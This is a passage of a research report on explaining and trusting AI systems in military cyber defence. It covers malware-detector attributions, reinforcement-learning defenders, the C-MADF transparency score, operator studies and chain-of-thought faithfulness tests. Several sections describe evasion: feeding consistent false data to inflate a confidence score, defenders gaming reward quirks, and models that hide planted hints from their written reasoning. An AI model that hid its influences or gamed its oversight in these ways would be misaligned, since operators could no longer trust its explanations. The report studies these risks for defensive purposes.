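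The black-box methods had particular trouble explaining why a model had classified something as harmless. They work only if some of the altered copies change the model's verdict, and zeroing a few features of a harmless app rarely does that. In one of the Android datasets, only 31 percent of the harmless apps had at least 5 percent of their copies classified as malicious. For the others, the explanation could be empty, and SHAP returned only zeros for one app. This matters after a real intrusion, when investigators want to know why the detector raised no alarm.

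The attributions were more useful for finding faults in the training data. The PDF detector relied heavily on JavaScript, which appeared in 88 percent of the malicious files and about 6 percent of the harmless ones. Warnecke and colleagues point out that an attacker might evade it by not using JavaScript. The detector also gave weight to the number of page-sized boxes in a document, which has little to do with security. Warnecke and colleagues found features like this in all four systems. An engineer who discovers before deployment that a detector depends on such a shortcut can fix the data and retrain. It doesn't matter much for this purpose if some explanations are wrong, because a real shortcut shows up across thousands of them.

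An investigator without white-box access can also query the model many times and train a copy on its outputs. Warnecke and colleagues did this for two of their networks and applied LRP to the copies. The copies of the Android network shared about seven of their top ten features with the original, and the copies of the PDF network shared five or six. The explanations from the Android copies were more similar to each other than to the original's, so similar explanations from several copies would not prove that the original relied on the same features.

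Explanations are also open to attack. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that an adversary can make the attributions from LIME and SHAP misleading.

A method's speed affects whether a force could run it continuously. For a defender that makes 10,000 decisions a day, explaining every decision would take about 13 hours of computing with SHAP, at 4.8 seconds each, and about eight minutes with LRP. But LRP needs the network's weights, which a supplier may refuse to hand over. The networks in these tests had only four to six layers, so a force would need to repeat the measurements on the detector it runs.

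### What drives a defender's choices

Unlike a detector, whose score concerns one moment, an automated defender makes a series of choices, each of which affects what it faces next. An explanation therefore also has to cover what the defender was trying to achieve. *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses CybORG, a simulator that represents the network of a manufacturing plant. The network has 13 machines in three sections. The attacker and defender take turns, and the attacker tries to reach one critical server and disrupt it.

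The defender receives the network's state each turn as 52 bits, four for each machine. Two bits record whether the attacker has scanned or exploited the machine, and the other two record whether the attacker has no access, user access or administrator access. The defender's policy uses these bits to select one of five actions: analyse a machine, stop malicious programs on it, restore it to an earlier clean version, set up a decoy, or do nothing.

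The reward consists entirely of penalties. Each turn, the defender loses 0.1 points for every ordinary machine on which the attacker has administrator access and 1 point for every server. Disruption of the critical server costs 10 points, and restoring any machine costs 1. Training favours policies with the highest expected total, in which later rewards count for slightly less:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

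With γ at 0.99, a 10-point loss a hundred turns from now counts as about 3.7 points today. The defender loses 0.1 points for each turn an intruder stays on an ordinary machine. Unless the intruder is likely to move on to something more valuable, restoring the machine improves the score only if the intruder would otherwise have stayed for more than about ten turns. A reviewer can work this out without inspecting the model's weights, which makes the reward one of the most readable parts of the system.

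CybORG includes two scripted attackers. One already knows the network's layout and heads straight for the critical server, while the other explores section by section. Foley and Highnam (2024), in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, report that a defender can reliably hold off both. The 2023 design has a specialist policy for each attacker and a controller that chooses between them after observing the first four turns.

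For the controller, a written rule worked better than a neural network. Foley and colleagues diagrammed each attacker's opening moves and noticed that only the exploring attacker scans two different machines in the first four turns. A rule based on this difference identified the attacker correctly in all 1,000 test games. Given the same four turns, the older neural-network controller recognised the direct attacker 76.8 percent of the time and never recognised the exploring attacker. The rule is easy to audit, but it works because the researchers could study both attackers in advance. It would classify any third attacker as one of those two.

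To explain the specialists, the researchers removed one kind of information at a time and measured the effect on the score. The specialist for the exploring attacker normally lost about 18 points in a game of 100 turns. Without the bits that record the attacker's access, it lost 781 on average, so the attacker must have disrupted the critical server repeatedly. Without the scanning bits, it lost about 45. SHAP also ranked access first and scanning second for all three specialists they examined.

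Foley and colleagues wanted to find out whether the defenders were protecting the network or had found some unintended way to score well. They interpret the importance of the access bits as a sign that the defenders are aware that they need to remove attackers. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the penalties depend on access, so a defender that had learned to exploit a quirk in the penalties would depend on the access bits too.

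Their results also show how much a feature ranking can miss. One specialist, trained only against the direct attacker, lost 13 points per game to that attacker and 270 to the exploring one. The specialist trained against the exploring attacker lost 18 points to it and 25 to the direct one. Both specialists ranked access first and scanning second, but the first lost more than ten times as many points as the second when it met an unfamiliar attacker. An auditor would have learned more from testing each defender against an unfamiliar attacker than from its SHAP values.

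### Watching the policy form

A finished policy shows little about how it came to prefer one action over another, so Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) examine the training process in *Unveiling the Black Box*. Their experiments explain simulated attackers in CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator, but they argue that the same methods would extend to defenders.

The framework has two layers. The strategic layer follows when an agent moves from exploring the network to exploiting what it has found. The tactical layer follows the agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. After each step, the training software compares the old estimate with a better-informed one. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

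error = reward + γ × (best Q-value in the next state) − old Q-value

Suppose a defender estimated that restoring a server would lead to a total reward of −3. It restores the server, receives the 1-point penalty, and reaches a state whose best Q-value is −0.5. The error is −1 + (0.99 × −0.5) + 3, or about 1.5, so the old estimate was too low by that amount. Large errors that persist late in training suggest that the agent ranks actions using unreliable estimates.

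Goel and colleagues found problems that a graph of total reward would hide. An attacking agent can keep repeating trivial connections that earn points without advancing the attack. Many developers use prioritised replay, which retrains an agent more often on the experiences with the largest errors. This is meant to speed up learning, but in large simulated networks it sometimes made learning worse. The researchers tested their framework only in simulation, with single agents, and have not yet tried it with practitioners.

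For the 02:00 case, training records like these could show that the defender had met very few examples of heavy but legitimate traffic, or that its estimates for isolating servers had never stabilized. They would not show why it isolated the server that night. They are also available only if the supplier kept them, because nobody can recover the training history from the finished weights.

### C-MADF and its transparency score

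The defenders above had to be explained after the fact. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) proposes the Causal Multi-Agent Decision Framework (C-MADF), which uses explanation to decide whether it may act. It works in four steps.

1. Software searches old logs for causes and effects. It begins by linking every pair of variables, then deletes a link if the two turn out to be statistically unrelated once other variables are taken into account.
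2. The resulting graph, together with a list of investigation stages written by people, becomes a roadmap of permitted steps. The system has 18 possible actions and cannot choose one that the roadmap rules out. It can't jump from a first alert to "threat mitigated", for example, without gathering evidence on the way.
3. Two policies evaluate the permitted actions. Training rewards the Blue policy for stopping threats, and the Red policy for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. The Red policy does not simulate an attacker.
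4. The system calculates an Explainability-Transparency Score, or ETS, for the proposed action. If the score is below a threshold, or if the two policies disagree too much, a person decides.

The roadmap is the most useful part for an auditor because an investigator with the log could check whether the system had passed through the required stages before it isolated a machine, without having to interpret a neural network. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if the chance of the system following a false causal link is at most ρ at each step, the expected number of such errors over T steps is at most ρT. For example, a chance of 2 percent per step gives at most 0.2 expected errors over ten steps. Applying this to a real network requires a value for ρ, which depends on the true causes and effects in that network, and nobody knows those completely.

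The ETS is a weighted average of three parts, each between 0 and 1:

ETS = w₁ × Clarity + w₂ × Completeness + w₃ × Confidence

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1, and each part is itself an average of three measurements.

- Clarity is high when a few features account for most of the decision, when a simple formula fits the Blue policy's estimates near the current state, and when small changes to the input leave the ranking of actions the same.
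- Completeness is high when the system met many similar states in training, when the Blue policy's actions in nearby states are varied, and when many different features contribute to the decision.
- Confidence is high when the best action is well ahead of the others, when repeated estimates of its value agree, and when the Blue and Red policies agree.

Some of these measurements conflict. Clarity is higher when a few features dominate and when the ranking of actions stays the same under small changes. Completeness is higher when many features contribute and when the actions chosen in nearby cases vary. A middling overall score could therefore mean several things, and an operator would need to see the parts separately.

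The average can also be high when human review is most needed. Suppose the weights are equal and the threshold is 0.7 (both figures are invented). The system meets traffic from newly installed logistics software, unlike anything in its training, and completeness drops to 0.2. But one feature dominates and both policies firmly favour isolation, so clarity and confidence are both 1.0. The ETS is 2.2 / 3, or 0.73, and the system isolates the server without asking anyone. Disagreement between the policies has its own threshold and can force a referral by itself. A force could make unfamiliarity do the same by adding a single written rule.

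Zhang and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a score of 0.82 that clears the threshold, but they do not give the threshold's value. They report that high scores went with strong causal support and close agreement between the policies, and low scores with weak evidence and disagreement. They give no figures, and the link with policy agreement is partly automatic because that agreement is one of the inputs to the score. They chose the weights by fitting the ETS to a target for each test scenario. The target included whether the action was correct according to the dataset's labels, which is an outside check, but it also included consistency with the system's own causal graph and the stability of its own policies.

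### What the score can certify

A score computed from a system's own outputs can show that its parts agree, that its answer doesn't change under small disturbances, and that the case resembles earlier ones. All three help in deciding which cases to send to a person, but they don't establish that the decision was right. The Blue and Red policies differ in their rewards and resulting weights, but they share their data, roadmap and network design, so a gap in the data could cause errors in both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest training the policies in more varied ways.

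An attacker could also take advantage of it. The paper assumes an intruder who can alter, delay or replay some of the incoming data, but who leaves at least one trustworthy source intact and cannot tamper with the defender's own software. If the false data are consistent with one another, the policies will agree and the score will be high. An intruder or dishonest supplier who controlled the software could make it print a high score.

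Certifying the ETS would require outside evidence of how often high-scoring decisions are wrong. If independent investigators checked 300 randomly chosen decisions that cleared the threshold and found no mistakes, the 3/n bound for clean tests would put the error rate among such decisions below about 1 percent, as long as the network and the attackers stayed much the same.

As a detector, C-MADF caught 96.1 percent of the attacks in CICIoT2023, a public dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices recorded in a laboratory. It raised false alarms on 1.8 percent of the harmless records, compared with 8.4 to 11.2 percent for the three rival detectors. C-MADF's false-alarm rate rose to 59.4 percent without the causal graph and to 21.2 percent without the Red policy. These figures are averages over three runs, and Zhang and colleagues say only that the standard deviation of each measure was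 below 0.02. The false-alarm rate of 0.018 could therefore have varied considerably between runs, but not by enough to account for C-MADF's lead over its rivals.

The paper also reports that 99.7 percent of C-MADF's alarms were genuine, but that share would be much lower on an ordinary network. The paper's results imply that about 85 percent of the test records were attacks. On a network where one record in a thousand is an attack, a million records would contain 1,000 attacks. C-MADF would catch 961 of them but also raise about 18,000 false alarms, so only about 5 percent of its alarms would be genuine.

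These tests also measured how well C-MADF recognises attacks, not how well it defends against them. It classified labelled records as attack or benign, and isolating a machine could not change the records that followed. The results are therefore evidence that the causal graph and the second policy reduce false alarms, but they do not show whether the roadmap leads to better decisions against an intruder who reacts.

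### What the simulators leave out

CybORG lets the defender's actions change what happens next, but it simulates only 13 machines. Each can be in one of nine conditions, which allows about 2.5 trillion combinations. Many of these could never occur, but a test of 1,000 games with 100 turns each reaches at most 100,000 of them. A military network may have thousands of machines, and an explanation that holds for the combinations tested may not hold for the rest.

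Researchers disagree somewhat about how realistic the defender's information is. Foley and colleagues point out that neither player in CybORG knows the true state of the network for certain, and that when an attack fails, the defender cannot tell exactly which attack it was. Dotterrer and colleagues still regard the simulated view as artificially simple. In CybORG, the defender receives four bits per machine, already condensed from the raw logs. An attribution to "the attacker has administrator access" would be much less informative on a real network, where that statement might itself be a guess by an opaque detector.

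Dotterrer and colleagues add that simulators often make agents learn tasks that existing security software already performs, whereas a human analyst would combine that software's results. If a force wants its automated defender to use a countermeasure outside its fixed set of actions, engineers have to change the model's structure, and explanations of the old model then describe a model no longer in use.

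CybORG also includes an emulator, which runs the same kind of network on rented cloud computers with the same actions. Foley and colleagues say this keeps the gap between simulation and reality small. The emulator can show whether a command to restore a machine works and how often it fails. Both of CybORG's attackers follow scripts, and the emulator doesn't add one that studies the defender and changes tactics. Neither the simulator nor the emulator can show whether an explanation would help a tired operator, which requires studies of people.

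For a commander, CybORG's most serious omission is the purpose of the network. The simulator deducts one point for restoring a machine, whether it is a spare laptop or a server that holds a convoy's movement orders, and it cannot record that anyone depends on a particular machine, except for the critical server. If a defender trained in CybORG took the logistics server offline, a completely faithful explanation of its decision would cover the attacker's access and the expected penalties but not the convoy, because the convoy played no part in the decision.

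## Studies of people: how analysts and military operators use and trust these systems

The person on shift has to account for whatever a detector or defender omits, such as the convoy. They usually start with an alarm that is probably false.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events in a day and 100 of them belong to attacks. A detector that catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless events raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Only about one alarm in 102 is genuine. The cause is the low base rate, which is the share of all events that are attacks:

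genuine share of alarms = (d × b) / [(d × b) + f × (1 − b)]

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate, which is 0.0001. Perfect detection would add just one true alarm. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent would leave about 100 false alarms, so about half of all alarms would be genuine.

If an analyst takes five minutes to review each alarm, reviewing all 10,098 would take about 840 hours, or 105 eight-hour shifts. An analyst who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99 percent of the time but would miss every attack the detector caught. A high rate of correct decisions is therefore poor evidence that analysts are using the detector well.

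The analyst wants an explanation that helps them quickly tell the 99 true alarms from the 9,999 false ones. If an explanation led the analyst to dismiss 90 percent of the false alarms and 5 percent of the true ones, about 1,000 false alarms and 94 true ones would remain, so one in twelve would be genuine. "Unusual volume of outgoing data" wouldn't achieve this, because most of the false alarms also involve something unusual. It would help more to know whether a backup was due, whether the same machine did the same thing last week, and who owns the machine, but much of that information is outside the model.

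### What practitioners ask for

For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners for about an hour each. Seven were managers and only two were analysts. The last participant joined in September 2022, so the answers concern detectors and written rules, not language-model agents.

Practitioners said they would abandon a tool that raised too many false alarms. They were more forgiving of missed attacks, because another tool might catch them. Thirteen of the 18 found machine-learning tools hard to use, partly because the alerts didn't indicate what to do next. One manager compared such tools to a car's "check engine light". Written rules weren't always easier to use. When a rule fired and nobody understood it, the same manager's staff looked for whoever had written it.

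The researchers then described four kinds of explanation and asked whether each would help:

- Sixteen people liked the idea of seeing similar past cases.
- Sixteen liked seeing the history of the file, address or program in question.
- Fifteen liked seeing which features had influenced the verdict most.
- Fourteen liked a confidence score.

Most of this was prediction, because few of the interviewees had used such explanations. Confidence scores were the most familiar kind, and only seven people had seen one. Ten people wanted explanations to help them check whether the model was right, and nine wanted help understanding the attack. Nobody thought a confidence score would help with the latter. Opinions of the score also differed. One manager would have sent everything below 70 percent for manual investigation, while a researcher said that a figure like 72 percent makes security people nervous.

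Several participants worried about wrong explanations. One engineer feared that such an explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. This mistake is especially easy to make because analysts are used to dismissing alarms and are nearly always right to do so. Another engineer wanted to see how 50 experienced colleagues had ranked similar alerts. That could save time, but if the colleagues had copied one another, one person's error would look like 50 independent judgements.

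Practitioners also wanted advice on what to do, such as which addresses to block. The manager who asked for it warned that wrong advice is riskier than a wrong general explanation. Another saw little need for such advice because his centre already had written playbooks that its leadership reviewed.

Mink and colleagues don't generalise from their 18 participants, and some of the participants' priorities may not transfer to armed forces. Only four considered resistance to deliberate deception important when choosing a tool. Defenders of military networks have more reason to care about it, because their opponents have the time and money to study their detectors.

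According to *Survey Perspective* (2025), analysts report that alerts from different products conflict with or duplicate one another. An explanation of one product's alert is not enough for an analyst to decide which product to believe.

Managers often decide how much a defensive system may do by itself, but they seldom have to work with those permissions on shift. *Navigating Autonomy* draws on 27 interviews with security experts, most of them in senior management. They weighed the type of task, the benefits, the risks and their trust in the tool. The tool's transparency influenced that trust.

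### What analysts did with an explanation tool

People can like the idea of having an AI's output explained and still never open the explanation. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, built an explanation tool into the software of a working security team and logged what the analysts clicked. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) describes the tool as a failure for the analysts it was meant to help.

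The team's eleven analysts took turns handling incidents at a large company and judged whether automated alerts about files needed further action. The new tool used a version of SHAP to rank the ten features that had contributed most to the model's verdict. The researchers collected data for 36 days before they introduced the tool and 43 days afterwards. The model raised 2,834 alerts in that time. Analysts promoted 17 of them for deeper investigation, and the published comparisons concern those 17.

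Before the explanation display was changed, analysts opened it in two of nine promoted cases. Afterwards, they opened the new one in two of eight. With only eight cases, the underlying rate for the new display could be anywhere from about 3 to 65 percent, so it is unclear whether analysts were more inclined to open it than the old one. When analysts opened an explanation, the average time to close the case rose from 85 minutes to 724, but each average covers only two cases, and one of the later two stayed open for almost a day. The researchers also sent the analysts a questionnaire about trust, but only one person completed it.

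The analysts agreed with the model in 15 of the 16 cases in which it gave a definite verdict. In the one disagreement, nobody opened the model's explanation, although it might have been most informative there. The analyst evidently had other grounds for doubt. The high agreement doesn't prove overreliance, since the model may have been right.

Some reasons for the failure were practical. The tool was in a separate program from the one analysts used to record their decisions, and some analysts missed the single day of training. But Nyre-Yu and colleagues also concluded that they had been wrong to assume that checking the model's reasoning was part of the analysts' work. Analysts found it quicker to use the suspicious file itself and other tools they already trusted.

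That conclusion applies better to suspicious files than to the 02:00 case. A file is still there to examine after the alert, but the transfer from the logistics server is over and the operator has only records of it. If those records are slow to search, the defender's own explanation may be the quickest evidence available, whether or not it is good.

The researchers also interviewed three people who maintained the models and whose work includes finding and correcting wrong verdicts. This group was more interested in the tool, but all three wanted the confidence score it lacked. A list of ten features can also mislead when a model uses many more. If the ten largest contributions add 0.4 towards "malicious" and 90 small ones together subtract 0.5, the list favours "malicious" even though the model reaches the opposite verdict. One suggestion from the interviews was to show the total on each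 side.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, like Sandia, found such tools hard to introduce. In *More Questions than Answers?*, Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2024) report challenges from the laboratory's effort to build explanations into cyber analysts' workflow.

Newer tools can explain an incident in prose. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (2025) describes experiments with 18 Google security analysts and 50 real incidents, including malware and phishing. Participants saw two summaries of the same incident side by side, each written by a person, a language model or both together, and explained which they preferred. The study rightly treats the factual accuracy of the model's summaries as a separate question, because participants could prefer a well-written summary that names the wrong cause. Research inside operational centres is at an early stage. In *Towards AI-Driven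 Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers*, Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026) call their work with a real centre a preliminary case study.

### More trust is not the same as calibrated trust

To measure calibrated trust, researchers need to know how often people accept the system's correct outputs and how often they accept its wrong ones. A questionnaire about whether people trust the system does not measure either rate.

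Take an invented experiment in which a defender recommends 100 isolations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Three groups of operators decide whether to accept them:

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right isolations accepted (of 80) | 60 | 76 | 70 |
| Wrong isolations accepted (of 20) | 8 | 18 | 4 |
| All isolations accepted (of 100) | 68 | 94 | 74 |
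| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 78 | 86 |

Explanation A produces the most acceptance and increases the number of correct decisions. Compared with no explanation, it adds 16 justified isolations but also raises wrongful ones from 8 to 18. It therefore does harm overall if a wrongful isolation is more than 1.6 times as harmful as a missed one, which may well be the case for a logistics server on the night of a convoy. Only explanation B improves calibration, but a study that measured acceptance alone would have ranked it below A.

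In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues asked members of the public to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. The help improved their decisions. Adding explanations of the system's answers did not improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct.

The Sandia group had found a related problem in an experiment with a broader group of people before it studied analysts. Participants often agreed with the AI system about a potentially malicious item regardless of what the explanation showed. Showing more of the model's features made no significant difference. The explanations don't seem to have caused the overreliance, but they didn't reduce it either.

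Explanations have also helped. In experiments funded by Australia's defence research organisation, people allocated resources with the help of an AI planning agent. The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* reports that those who received explanations performed better and trusted the agent more than those who received none. Better performance is stronger evidence of a benefit than trust alone, although, as with explanation A, average performance can improve while people also accept more errors. The task wasn't about cyber operations, but a planning agent's reasons may be easier to use than a detector's, because they concern goals and trade-offs that a person would consider anyway.

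Operators might calibrate their trust better if a system also displayed its limits. *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, from the British and American defence research programme DAIS ITA, recommends systems that reveal both what they know and what they do not know. At 02:00, such a system could display a message that the new logistics software resembles nothing in the defender's training. The programme also found that users preferred explanations by example for images and sound, and LIME for text. As with the Google summaries, this preference doesn't establish that people made better decisions with the format they liked.

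### How much autonomy a team can supervise

Some researchers treat the AI system as a member of the team and ask how much autonomy it should have. *Adapt and Overcome* asked 103 participants to read ten short scenarios each about incident response, in which the system's autonomy varied. Twenty-two of them then gave longer interviews. The study concludes that a team can adjust the system's autonomy for each phase of the team's work, depending on how predictable the tasks are and how formal the procedures are. For example, the system might block known malicious addresses without asking during routine monitoring, but ask permission once an unusual incident began. The participants judged imagined teammates, so their answers show which arrangements people find acceptable but not how they would perform under them.

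Teams can perform worse when an AI agent has too little autonomy or too much. *A Human-AI Teaming Approach to Closing the Talent Gap in Critical Infrastructure* (Hauptman, 2025) reviews research in which agents that needed too much supervision added to people's workload and stress. As agents became more autonomous, people lost track of what the agents were doing and of the consequences. Studies in cybersecurity and medicine found that this could lead to catastrophic failures, because nobody was in a position to correct the agent's mistake. Teams did much better when they could change the agent's level of autonomy themselves.

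The choice is harder on a night shift, when few people are awake to approve actions. A force then has the most to gain from letting the defender act alone, but an operator who has approved nothing for hours is poorly prepared to judge an important action. Hauptman also describes participants in a study of an AI network agent who wanted its messages to arrive through the team's existing channels. They expected separate updates to add to their mental load, which fits the experience at Sandia.

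People can also stop trusting a system for reasons other than technical error. Dotterrer and colleagues cite research in which a decision that people saw as unethical destroyed their confidence in the agent and damaged their trust in the organisation that used it. If the 02:00 server had belonged to a field hospital, the crew might have stopped using the defender altogether, even if its record on intrusions was excellent. That reaction would be understandable, but it could leave the network less protected.

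### Evidence from military users

The United Kingdom's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme was one of the few to test automated defence with military users. The Ministry of Defence's research laboratory funded the programme from March 2022 to March 2025, and it developed defenders with reinforcement learning. Frazer-Nash, which led this research, reports in *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) that the teams built prototypes for people and machines to work together. They evaluated these with military users to explore how different levels of autonomy could build trust and encourage adoption. Frazer-Nash does not report how many users took part, what was measured or what the results were. The aim is a concern because a trial that counts increased trust as success might reward explanation A.

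*Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?* (Revell, 2023) describes a display that one of the programme's teams built for cyber analysts, which separated what had happened, when, where, why, and how. The team found that following an incident step by step and reviewing it afterwards called for different designs, which matches the different needs of the operator and the investigator. Replays of the scenario, Shapley values and a breakdown of the reward could help explain why the autonomous defender had acted. User evaluations, some of them anecdotal, indicated that people also needed to see the context and the possible remedies.

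Another team in the programme built a readable model for spotting malicious insiders. Users could query it case by case through a clear interface, but it was poor at telling malicious staff from innocent ones. An operator could easily have trusted such a system because it was clear. Revell warns researchers to separate the quality of a defensive agent's performance from that of its explanation. Otherwise, participants may rate a good explanation too low because the agent lost, or a bad one too high because it won.

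American work has concentrated on planning. A project for the US Department of Defense designed an AI "junior cyber analyst" for the planners of cyber protection teams, the military units that defend important networks. In more than 20 interviews, the researchers found that these teams had huge stores of incident data but no time to analyse them. Planners also have to brief commanders and answer questions, so a recommendation they cannot justify is of little use. The design therefore covers three levels of information: which data the system used, how it reached its assessment, and what it expects an attacker to do next.

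Ten experts reviewed mock-up screens of the junior analyst in three sessions. They liked the idea and kept asking for ways to correct the system because, for example, network maps are often out of date and some alarming patterns occur harmlessly every time a machine starts. In the 02:00 case, a way to correct the system would let the logistics staff's explanation reach the defender instead of ending with a phone call. The system was still a design, so no planner had made a real decision with it. Earlier military experiments on the same three levels of information did involve decisions, and covered perimeter defence, infantry support and convoy routes. They found better performance and less over- and underreliance.

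Studies of military analysts using existing tools are small. Mink and colleagues mention a survey of six analysts at a US Navy security centre who used two machine-learning tools. It found problems such as missing documentation and inconsistent screens. These problems are more mundane than an unreadable neural network, but an analyst without basic documentation won't get as far as trying to interpret the network.

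Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. It didn't study soldiers or cyber operations. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave similarly, a short introductory course could make an operator more likely to accept a system's mistaken recommendation to isolate a machine. But soldiers may behave differently because they have training, a chain of command and responsibility for the consequences.

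Organisations also shape trust. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a study of military command based on interviews and published research, argue that commanders need training and experience in how to trust a system, and that better technology alone won't be enough. They add that trust in a system usually includes trust in its supplier. For example, an operator may leave the server offline because they trust the headquarters that chose the defender, even if they have no opinion about the defender's accuracy.

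### Trust in offensive systems

Almost no published research examines the people who operate offensive AI systems. Twelve of the 18 practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed had some knowledge of offensive security, but the questions were about tools that detect attacks. The UK programme and the junior analyst were both for defence. Secrecy probably explains part of the gap, and armed forces may hold studies that outsiders can't see. There is therefore hardly any public evidence on whether operators trust offensive systems.

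A commander who authorises an offensive operation needs to predict several things that matter less in defence, including how far the operation will spread. ECHOTRIBBLE's planned agents would copy themselves to nearby devices. If each copy makes an average of 0.9 new copies, there will be about 10 copies in total. If each makes 1.1, there will be roughly 1,300 after 50 rounds, provided that there are enough machines to reach. A test on a replica network could easily miss so small a difference, because the rate depends on how the real devices connect. An explanation of why the agent chose its first target wouldn't help the commander much, but a hard limit on the number of copies would help more, as long as the agent's software enforces it reliably.

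Side effects depend on what else uses the target. A server that supports an enemy headquarters may also handle a hospital's appointments, and the agent can take account of this only if it detects that use and gives it weight. The commander would want to know what the agent checks before it acts, what it does when those checks are inconclusive, and whether anyone can reverse the effect.

Using an agent can expose the attacker's own tools. An enemy that captures a copy may work out who sent it, repair the flaw that let it in and reuse the code. A successful break-in can therefore be a poor decision if it reveals a method the force needs for something more important. Dotterrer and colleagues write that no current benchmark tries to measure how well agents weigh results against the risk of identification, or judge when to expose a tool. They add that an attacker may get only one attempt at some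 stages, because the target is watching.

This also makes it hard to calibrate trust by experience. A defensive analyst sees thousands of alarms and gradually learns which to ignore, but an offensive commander may see only ten operations in a year. Even if all ten succeed, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 26 percent, and that assumes the operations were similar and independent. Feedback may also be missing, because when an agent goes silent, the commander may not know whether it erased itself as planned or the enemy is studying it.

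### From these studies to a crew at 02:00

Interviews are a good way to learn what people know about their own work, such as whom they call about a puzzling rule. They are much weaker evidence about automation bias, because people who accept a machine's error often don't notice it. Surveys with imagined scenarios have a similar weakness, because participants can say that a human should approve every isolation without ever having to wake someone to get that approval.

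The duty operator's task at 02:00 also differs from most of the tasks above, because the operator has to decide whether to undo an action already taken. Analysts at Sandia decided whether to pursue an alert, and participants in laboratory experiments accepted or rejected advice. An operator who reconnects the server takes personal responsibility for any intruder still inside, whereas leaving it offline looks like the machine's decision. That could make people more willing to accept a wrongful isolation than they would have been to approve it beforehand, but none of these studies measured the difference.

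A realistic experiment would need to be large. To detect whether an explanation cuts operators' acceptance of wrong isolations from 40 to 20 percent, researchers would need about 80 wrong isolations in each group by the usual statistical standards. If the defender is wrong one time in ten, each group needs 800 decisions, or 40 shifts of 20 decisions each. The real number would be higher because decisions by the same operator tend to resemble one another. Researchers can plant more errors to save time, but operators who meet a mistake in every third case will become more suspicious than they would be on a real shift.

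Researchers can still measure behaviour without interrupting the work, as the click records at Sandia showed. Balis and O'Neill mention a US programme seeking objective ways to measure pilots' trust in AI during simulated dogfights. A force could do something similar in cyber exercises that already run through the night. After a server was isolated, the software would record whether the operator opened the evidence, how long the server stayed offline and who reversed the isolation. One or two of the isolations could be mistakes that the operator would discover only by ringing the logistics staff.

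## Laboratory studies of language models: written reasoning and internal activity

If a language-model agent had isolated the logistics server at 02:00, the investigator could have read its chain of thought, the text it wrote before acting. An intrusion detector produces no such text. Investigators used this kind of text after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and reading it requires no mathematical training. An investigator with white-box access could also study the agent's activations. AI companies and civilian researchers have measured how much chains of thought and activations can reveal, but none of the studies below tested a military system.

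### Planting a hint

A chain of thought helps an auditor only if it mentions what influenced the agent. Researchers can test this by planting an influence and checking whether the chain of thought mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a four-step test of this kind on 12 open-weight models, meaning models whose developers publish the weights.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
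2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer. One hint claims that a Stanford professor favours that answer, and another claims that the model itself chose it in an earlier conversation.
3. Count the model as influenced if it switches to the hinted answer.
4. In those cases only, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple ratio:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

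Written hints changed the models' answers 10,276 times, and the models acknowledged the hints in 7,161 of those cases, or 69.7 percent. The rate was 79.4 percent when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5 percent when it cited the model's own earlier answer. An agent that reopens a security incident will often find its own first verdict in the file, and it could repeat that verdict without acknowledging it, in what looks like a fresh analysis.

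Anthropic researchers used the same method on two models in 2025. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that influenced its answers 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in less than 2 percent of cases. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8 percent, but this doesn't show that the model improved, because his hints were more explicit, his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and the supplier may have updated the model.

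Measured faithfulness depends heavily on the scoring method. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same cases in three ways and got overall rates of 74.4, 82.6 and 69.7 percent. One method accepts any chain of thought that contains certain keywords and sends the rest to a panel of language models. A stricter method asks a single language model whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a model writes "a professor favours B, but I will work it out myself" and then arrives at B, the keyword method counts this as an acknowledgment, but the stricter judge might not. For the professor hint, the keyword method gave 97.3 percent and the stricter judge gave 53.9 percent.

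Results for six of the 12 models show how much depends on what the researcher counts, and on which text the researcher reads:

| Model | Faithful, strict judge (%) | Faithful, keywords first (%) | Hint mentioned in chain of thought (%) | Hint mentioned in final answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 94.7 | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3 | 96.0 | 97.8 | 3.0 |
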